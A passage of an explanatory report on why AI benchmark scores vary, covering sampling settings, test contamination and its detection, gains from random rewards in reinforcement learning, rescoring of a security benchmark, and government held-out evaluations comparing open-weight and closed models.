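Some differences between scores come from the settings. The temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. At zero the software always picks that token, and at higher values it picks others more often. A related setting, top_p, excludes the least probable tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top_p moved it by up to 8. Higher temperatures generally gave better scores but more variation between runs. The researchers recommend finding the best settings for each model and using them on every test. Using a single temperature for all models could favour whichever model it happens to suit.

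The prompt and the limit on answer length also affected scores. The models were most accurate when the prompt asked for a mathematical solution and used the chat format from their training. A low limit on output tokens cut off long chains of thought before the model reached an answer.

The evidence that hardware affects scores is weaker. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, the AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each score was an average of ten runs, as elsewhere in the paper, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of the five scores. Zhu and colleagues split three of the distilled models across two GPUs instead of running each on one, which changes the order of some calculations, and the scores moved by less than 2 points. The choice of evaluation software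 made no difference to one model's score and a 4.5-point difference to another's, but with only three runs each, the 4.5-point difference could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues also tested several choices that developers rarely mention. Some AIME questions come with a diagram, and public copies of the test either include it as drawing code or leave it out. Switching between copies changed scores by up to 3.9 points, far more than chance would explain after 64 attempts. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed the distilled models' scores by at most 2 points. The largest effects were on GPQA Diamond, where reordering the answer options changed the four distilled models' scores by 7 to 12 points.

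Their estimate of chance variation is unreliable, though. They ran the standard test twice with the same configuration and treated any change larger than the difference between those runs as an effect of the setting. On AIME 2024, 18 of 20 models got the same average both times, to one decimal place. Independent runs would almost never agree so closely, so the second run probably reused the same random draws. Changes of one or two points in their results may be due to chance.

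DeepSeek's published scores come out of this well. The table compares them with the re-runs by Zhu and colleagues, in percent.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024, DeepSeek | AIME 2024, re-run | GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek | GPQA Diamond, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 31.2 | 33.8 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 69.2 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 67.4 |

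The AIME scores agree to within 2.3 points. Using different settings, Hochlehnert and colleagues got 28.7 and 52.3 for the two smaller models. On GPQA Diamond, the re-runs gave higher scores than DeepSeek had reported, probably because the standard configuration always put the correct answer first. Most models did worse when the researchers placed it at random. A developer could have gained several points by leaving the correct answer first, but DeepSeek's lower scores suggest that it didn't do this.

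*Evaluation is All You Need* accuses developers of "strategic overclaiming" in its subtitle. Its experiments show that favourable settings can produce gains as large as the ones developers advertise, but they contain no evidence that anyone chose settings to get such gains. Several of the researchers had built TinyR1, one of the models the paper compares.

### Which training gains survived

After R1's release, many groups trained its 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model further with reinforcement learning and reported higher scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested these models on identical rented machines with the same software. They tuned the settings for each model and averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on MATH-500. Some of their average scores, in percent, are below.

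| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 |

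The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the re-run showed no statistically significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. It gained about 8 points on each of the two AIME exams, which is at least roughly three times the standard error between runs.

The paper draws a sharper distinction between DeepScaleR and FastCuRL than its results support. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025, and the second gain is still more than twice its standard error. FastCuRL also did slightly better than DeepScaleR on AMC and MATH-500. The paper's opening figure makes the gains look weaker than they are because it compares them with the spread of the starting model's single runs. An average of ten runs can reveal a real improvement smaller than that spread.

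DeepScaleR's developers announced that it surpassed o1-preview. Under the re-run's settings, it averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024, which is still higher than its starting model but below both of OpenAI's scores for o1-preview, 42.0% and 44.6%.

Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned from R1. Oat-Zero, trained from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, up from 64.3%. It gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such differences as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the training helped on familiar problems without improving general skill. Memorised questions are one possible cause.

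Supervised fine-tuning on solutions generated by stronger reasoning models produced the largest gains in the re-run. OpenThinker2, trained this way from a 7-billion-parameter general model, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the general model's standard chat version. The researchers regard fine-tuned models as less prone to overfitting than those trained by reinforcement learning. Their results don't show this consistently, because OpenThinker2 scored 81.6% on MATH-500, below its predecessor's 88.3%.

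### When the scoring rule changes the order

A score can also change without anyone running the model again. CTI-REALM is a security benchmark in which an AI agent reads a report about a cyberattack, searches a store of computer logs and writes a rule to detect the attack. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on its 50 tasks. When they re-scored the saved results with their own metrics, the median open-weight model went from leading to trailing on two of the five stages.

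| Stage | Original rule: open-weight | Original rule: closed | New rule: open-weight | New rule: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying attack techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Running log searches | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The original rule for the first of these stages gives credit if the correct techniques' catalogue numbers appear anywhere in what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and doesn't penalise wrong guesses. The new rule grades only the techniques that the agent attached to its final detection rule. The four models that gained most from the change, Grok-4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, are also the four that return their reasoning in encrypted form. The original rule had probably put them at a disadvantage because their reasoning couldn't be searched.

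For log searches, an agent originally passed if two different searches returned results. Garg and colleagues instead checked whether the agent had tested the search it finally submitted. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.52 to 1.00, because the model made few searches but always tested its final one. The score of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra fell from 0.78 to 0.48.

The new metrics are closer to what a security team needs, since the team will use the final rule and not the agent's notes. But the reversal is in the group medians, and the open-weight group includes several small models. The best open-weight and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on every new metric, which the researchers consider too small a gap to rank them.

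Two other results from the study show that the overall ranking is fragile. The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages and gives it zero for the whole task, including any stages it had already passed. DeepSeek's V4-Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when it had enough messages. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-flash came first with 0.743 under a limit of 300 messages, ahead of Kimi K3. A statistical test put that lead just above zero. The test accounted for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs of the same model, and in a separate full run GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.703, which would have placed it third.

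### Larger tests are steadier

Much of the instability on AIME comes from how short it is. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested reasoning with a program that can generate as many new questions as a tester wants and work out the correct answers itself. It builds the questions from logical structures and invented words. The model reads a general rule and then a series of updates, some of which create exceptions, and has to say after each update whether a conclusion still holds.

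The researchers ran eight models on 20 fresh sets of questions for each of two kinds of reasoning. Each set contained 30 conversations, with roughly 130 questions for one kind and 380 for the other. For five of the eight models, the standard deviation between sets was below 4% of the average score on both kinds. Unlike the spread between repeated AIME runs, this spread reflects chance in the choice of questions as well as variation in the model's answers.

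Sadhu and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.949, which means that about 95% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between models and kinds of task, and about 5% from the change of questions. The figure is high partly because the averages ranged from 47% to 93%. A single set of questions may still fail to separate two good models. The standard deviations were 2.4 to 5.4 points, and two versions of Google's Gemma 4 averaged 79.1% and 79.0% on one kind of reasoning. A tester can solve this by generating more questions, which is impossible with a past exam.

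*ClosureBench* (2026), a reasoning test with 960 questions, gives similar evidence about temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1, with three runs per model, changed overall accuracy by less than a point for four models. A narrower measure, based on questions where a change of assumptions should change the answer, was much less stable, and one DeepSeek model lost 16 points on it. A large test can therefore have a steady total while its scores for individual skills remain noisy.

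### Why closed models are harder to re-run

Outsiders can't re-run o1 or its successors in the same way, because OpenAI can change the model behind the service. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) warns that a name without a date, such as "gpt-4o", can refer to different versions over time, and recommends using dated names. A dated name helps only while OpenAI keeps that version running.

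Testers also can't control every setting. OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature, and a direct request that includes one returns an error. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with an economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call, but it reports that the intermediary service handling the requests silently dropped the setting for OpenAI's reasoning models. A researcher who didn't know this could report a temperature that was never applied. OpenAI's hidden reasoning also counts towards the output limit, so testers have to set the limit high enough to cover both the reasoning and the visible answer.

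Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. A service processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. Different batch sizes can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that calculated the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This kind of software reduces a server's output by about a third, and commercial services don't currently guarantee that they use it.

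The effect on scores is usually modest. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) reports standard deviations of 1 to 4 points in pass rates over five runs of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero on a set of programming tasks. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a standard deviation of 1.8 points for GPT-4o over three runs on a set of long puzzles. Testers can average out this variation with enough runs, but averaging doesn't correct for an unannounced change of model.

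Temperature zero can also make results look more certain than they are. *GYROval* cites a warning from the researcher Evan Miller that lowering the temperature may only move the uncertainty from the runs to the questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly at normal temperature. At zero, it will give the same answer nearly every time, so the question counts as either a full success or a full failure. Repeated runs then agree, but the score depends more on which questions are in the test.

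Open weights avoid these problems only if the tester runs the model or controls the server. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) used R1 through DeepSeek's online service, which ignored the temperature settings, as a closed model might have.

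## Checking whether the test questions were in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Repeat runs can't rule it out, because a model that has memorised a test will score just as well each time. Developers train language models on text collected from across the web, where the questions and solutions of most public benchmarks are available, so they can contaminate a model without meaning to.

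Test questions can appear in the training data in altered form. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) separates verbatim copies from altered ones such as paraphrases, and notes that translated questions are harder still to detect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder problem. A model that has seen three questions of one type may still have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only be continuing a familiar pattern. Reasoning models train on large sets of competition problems, so this can apply to them even if no test question leaked. Few people would call such practice cheating, since human contestants also practise on past papers, but it makes a high AIME score weaker evidence about other kinds of problem.

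### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for text that overlaps with the test. Programs usually look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating a question as suspicious if 8-gram matches cover more than 80% of it. A match shows the model had access to the text, but not that it memorized it or scored higher because of it. Finding no match rules out only near-verbatim copies.

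DeepSeek describes how it filtered test questions out of its training data in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It removed any text from the base model's training data that shared a 10-gram with a test question or reference solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later training stages, DeepSeek took its mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter.

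Not all of the six million texts were leaked questions, because many AIME problems end with a stock phrase like "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m + n", which is long enough to produce a 10-gram match by itself. The filter was strict about verbatim text but can't catch rewording. For example, one MATH-500 question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). A web page could contain the same problem, worded as "How far apart are (2, −6) and (−4, 3)?", without sharing ten consecutive words with the original.

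DeepSeek acknowledges this gap and warns that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. The warning should probably also cover later tests such as the 2024 AIME, which took place months before the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024. Test solutions could also have entered the training data through answers written by other models. DeepSeek says that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If one of those answers reworded the solution to a test question, the filter would have missed it. Outsiders can't repeat the search because DeepSeek hasn't published the data.

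Two of the results in R1's score table are less likely to be inflated by memorised answers. The LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, after the base model's cut-off, and R1 did slightly better on them than o1. Some risk remains, because DeepSeek gives no date limit for the programming problems in its later training. The 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad also came after the cut-off. R1 scored 78.8 on it and 79.8 on AIME 2024, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 67.6 and 63.6. R1's lead over o1-mini was therefore 5 points smaller on the newer contest, a difference that chance could easily produce on exams with so few questions. If memorised answers had added 20 points to R1's AIME score, its lead would probably have shrunk much more.

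### Asking a model to finish the question

Testers who have a model's weights but not its training data can look for memorised text in the model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off test questions partway through and had models continue them by always choosing the most probable next token. They counted how often the models reproduced the missing text exactly and how often the continuation contained the correct answer. They mainly tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which many groups use as a starting point for reasoning models, and Meta's Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text.

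| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen's high rates on three older tests are very hard to explain without memorisation. In one case, a general-purpose Qwen model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question as in the original, with 2²⁴ being a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Mathematical skill would not help a model guess the rest of that question. The 0.4% rate on MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, shows that models don't necessarily memorise old public tests.

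A positive result needs a baseline, because the end of a question is sometimes predictable. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 questions, which were written after Meta trained it.

The comparison of answers is weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues suggest. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. But this version of Llama, which has had no chat training, answered only 1.6% correctly when given the full questions in the same format. The chat version of Llama is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% correctly with full questions and 15.0% with truncated ones, so either a model can sometimes reach the answer without the whole question, or some of the questions were in Llama's training data too. Qwen kept about three quarters of its full-question score of 72.2%, while the chat version of Llama kept about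 a third.

A model's failure to complete the questions is much weaker evidence than success. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the questions, but the finished Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba trained further from that base, completed only 7.4%. Both had the same initial training data, so the further training made the model less likely to recite the questions even though it had already been exposed to them. Outsiders can use closed models only in their finished form, so o1's failure to complete the questions would prove little. They can run the test on R1's base model because its weights are public.

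A similar test exists for multiple-choice questions such as those in GPQA. Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options and asked the model to fill it in. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) reports that some commercial models could do this. A wrong option doesn't follow from the science, so a model that reproduces its wording has probably seen it.

### Changing the numbers or the wording

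Testers can also change the numbers or the story in the questions and see whether the score falls. A large fall suggests that the model had memorised the originals, provided the new versions are as clear and no harder. If the score stays about the same, the model isn't simply recalling answers, but it may still depend on a memorised method. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) make this objection to altered questions in general, because the altered versions require the same reasoning.

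Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete over half of MATH-500 from memory, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it stayed accurate when the researchers put new numbers into questions from common mathematics benchmarks. The model had evidently memorized the text of many questions and could also solve variants of them, so a positive result on one test for contamination doesn't mean that the whole score comes from recall. When the researchers retold the questions with a different narrative, however, the model stopped using its usual method of writing a short Python program.

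### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* mainly studies reinforcement learning with rewards that have little or nothing to do with the right answer. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, and varied only what earned a reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
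| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards almost never improved models from other families. On Llama 3 and on OLMo 2, a family with open training data, they generally had no effect or made the model worse.

Random rewards can change what a model writes because of GRPO's clipping, the rule that keeps updates small. Without clipping, the rewards and penalties should cancel out on average. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores further rewards for it but still applies penalties, and it does the reverse once the probability has fallen by more than 20%. Both rules push the token back towards its old probability. Wu and colleagues give the example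 of a token that starts at 85%. It can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so only the upward push ever operates. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the two pushes roughly balance. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

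The two groups broadly agree on this mechanism but disagree about what it strengthens. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python, which it did in 65% of its answers before the extra training, though it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Beginning each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." also made the model use code more often, without any training, and raised its score by 15 points. The same opening lowered the score of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points. The habit isn't the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 when the reward also required an answer without Python.

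Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have seen before. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never occur, and they gave partial credit instead. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, the reward is

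$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is about 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and one that is off by 100 earns about 0.49. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems of 5 and 10 steps. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and these faded on the 10-step problems. Reversing the reward ruined the model's performance.

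Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500, but this experiment doesn't settle it. Besides being new to the model, the long arithmetic problems require different skills from MATH-500 and were trained with a different reward. The model is also less sure of each digit, so clipping has less to strengthen, by the researchers' own account. *Spurious Rewards* has a better comparison. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, which Qwen could have seen, while substitutes for correct rewards changed the AIME 2025 score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. This difference favours memorisation, though with 30 questions per exam it is far from conclusive, and the model's success with altered numbers supports the habit as the explanation instead.

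Both explanations are probably partly right, and some of the gain comes from the chat format. With the official format, training on random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.4% to about 70.8%, but the untrained model already scores 72.2% without that format. The training may therefore mostly have recovered ability that the format had suppressed.

Later work hasn't ended the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies clipping with training questions that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math hadn't seen, because the datasets aren't among the model's listed sources. That evidence relies on the developer's list and doesn't show whether the model had seen the test questions. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect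 genuine capability improvements", so the two sides now agree on the most important point for benchmark claims.

These results are relevant to several of R1's distilled versions, which DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5, and to the many small reasoning models whose developers reported gains on MATH-500. They aren't direct evidence about R1 itself, which DeepSeek trained from its own base model.

### Contests held after the training

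Questions written after a model was trained can't have been in its training data. Testers can compare the model's scores on older and newer questions, and a sharp drop suggests it had memorised the older ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's results on harder competition problems published after its training cut-off. Similar scores on both sets suggest memorisation added little. Either result can mislead if one set is harder. In the 2025 re-runs, for instance, R1's smallest distilled model scored about 6 points lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, a gap the choice of questions could easily explain.

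MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that most leading models had AIME 2024 questions in their training data, and they consider that exam unsuitable for measuring ability. R1 had one of its best results against o1 on that exam. Their scores for later models on four 2025 contests look much better for open-weight developers. Each model made four attempts per question, and scores are in percent.

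| Model | Weights | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 95.0 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | open | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 91.7 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| GLM 4.5 | open | 93.3 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 71.3 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 87.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 58.1 | 79.5 |

The best open-weight model, from OpenAI, finished 2 points behind GPT-5, which is too close to rank them on 130 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched or nearly matched GPT-5 on three contests but was 14 points behind on CMIMC, a university-run contest.

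The contests took place in the first half of 2025, before GPT-5 and all three open-weight models in the table came out, so the training data for these models may have included the questions. MathArena marks such cases on its leaderboard. The risk is lower than for AIME 2024 scores, but it applies to both closed and open models.

Fresh questions also become less useful once models answer nearly all of them correctly. By May 2026, MathArena had added AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that leading models were scoring near the maximum on the easier contests. MathArena now also draws questions from newly published research papers and replaces them regularly. As of May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the strongest model overall and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strongest open-weight model. Running every model on every test costs too much, so MathArena estimates the missing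 results statistically, and its overall ranking depends partly on those estimates.

### Closed models and the coding benchmarks

Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models either, but OpenAI has published evidence that some of these models had seen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs and fixes are all on the public web. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created, and advised other developers to do the same.

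OpenAI began to suspect that test questions were in the training data when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that the parameter might have been added in a particular version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three closed models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced details of the original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the wording of one task and its fix from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

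The post gives examples but doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised or how much this raised its score. It also doesn't cover o1 or any open-weight model, including R1. The near-tie between R1 and o1 on this benchmark may therefore partly reflect memorisation by one or both models.

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the 500. Some tests required details that the task description left out, which favors a model that has memorized the original fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Those faults are separate from contamination, but they make it hard to conclude much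 from GLM-5.2's 3.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro.

Contamination of both models cancels out only if it raised their scores equally. If memorised questions added 6 points to an open-weight model's score and 2 to a closed model's, a tie would hide the open-weight model's 4-point deficit. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) reports signs of contamination in prominent open-weight and closed models, based on a test in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers argue that a chain of thought can make a remembered answer look as if the model worked it out.

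There is no dependable way to correct the scores for contamination. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found no detection method that worked consistently across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested existing methods on 25 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are far easier to examine than o1. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

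## Independent tests on questions the developers have not seen

No method reliably corrects a score for contamination, so the alternative is a held-out test, whose questions nobody has published. The most extensive held-out tests of open-weight models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST, the US government's standards institute. CAISI found that leading open-weight models of 2026 scored nearly as well as their closed counterparts on public science and mathematics questions, but far worse on its unpublished tests.

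### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones DeepSeek did well on. It ran the model on cloud GPUs it controlled, with reasoning set to maximum and DeepSeek's recommended temperature, context length, system prompt and other settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out mistakes in its installation.

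CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, followed much the same procedure. This time CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers, and the matching scores suggest that the compression did little harm. They also suggest that a faulty installation is an unlikely, though possible, reason for low scores on other tests. A model can answer GPQA and AIME questions without tools, so this check could miss a fault in how the test software handles tool calls.

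CAISI has to test closed models through cloud services. For the comparison with GLM-5.2, it used versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with their system-level safety filters switched off. Refusals should therefore have affected these scores less than those in Moonshot's table for K3.

On tasks that require tools, the models work in the same simple scaffold, a "ReAct" agent. The model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes or exhausts its budget. CAISI counts the budget in weighted tokens:

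$$\text{weighted tokens} = \text{output} + 0.23 \times \text{unique input} + 0.02 \times \text{total input}$$

An agent rereads its accumulated text at every step, so its total input grows much faster than its unique input. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads one million unique tokens, or 15 million counting repeats. Its weighted total is 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000 = 930,000 tokens. The weighted limit is 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified and one million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, two benchmarks that CAISI developed.

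PortBench is an unpublished test in which an agent receives a working command-line program and must rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases the new version passes. CAISI's other held-out test in May was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples. CAISI used the "semi-private" puzzles, which are not public, although a limited number of outside parties may have seen them.

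### Scores for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The table gives CAISI's May results in percent. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 ran at "max" effort and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh". OTIS-AIME, PUMaC and SMT are sets of high-school competition problems, FrontierScience contains expert-level science questions, and CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard security exercises.

| Benchmark | Form | Published? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
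| GPQA Diamond | questions | yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | questions | yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | questions | yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | questions | yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | questions | yes | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | questions | no | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | agent tasks | yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | agent tasks | yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
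| PortBench | agent tasks | no | 44 | 60 | 78 |

On the five public sets of questions, V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 or one point behind. On PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points, and GPT-5.5 by twice those margins. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models overall, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's report did not include PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 or CTF-Archive-Diamond.

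The July assessment of GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The table gives selected scores in percent, each with its standard error.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
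| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |

GLM-5.2's half-point lead over Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond could easily be due to chance. On PortBench it trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference (about 6 points). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

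GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. A drop of that size would have put GLM-5.2 clearly behind Opus 4.8 on OTIS-AIME, where it narrowly led. CAISI seems to have used the prompt only for GLM-5.2, since the mathematics scores it reports for V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are the same as in May, before GLM-5.2 came out.

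### Earlier results, including R1

CAISI had already found this kind of unevenness in 2025. That September it compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four US models. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. In December it published scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was close to GPT-5 on GPQA (83.8 against 86.9) and slightly ahead on SMT 2025 (93.1 against 91.8), but far behind on Cybench, another set of security exercises (40.0 against 73.5).

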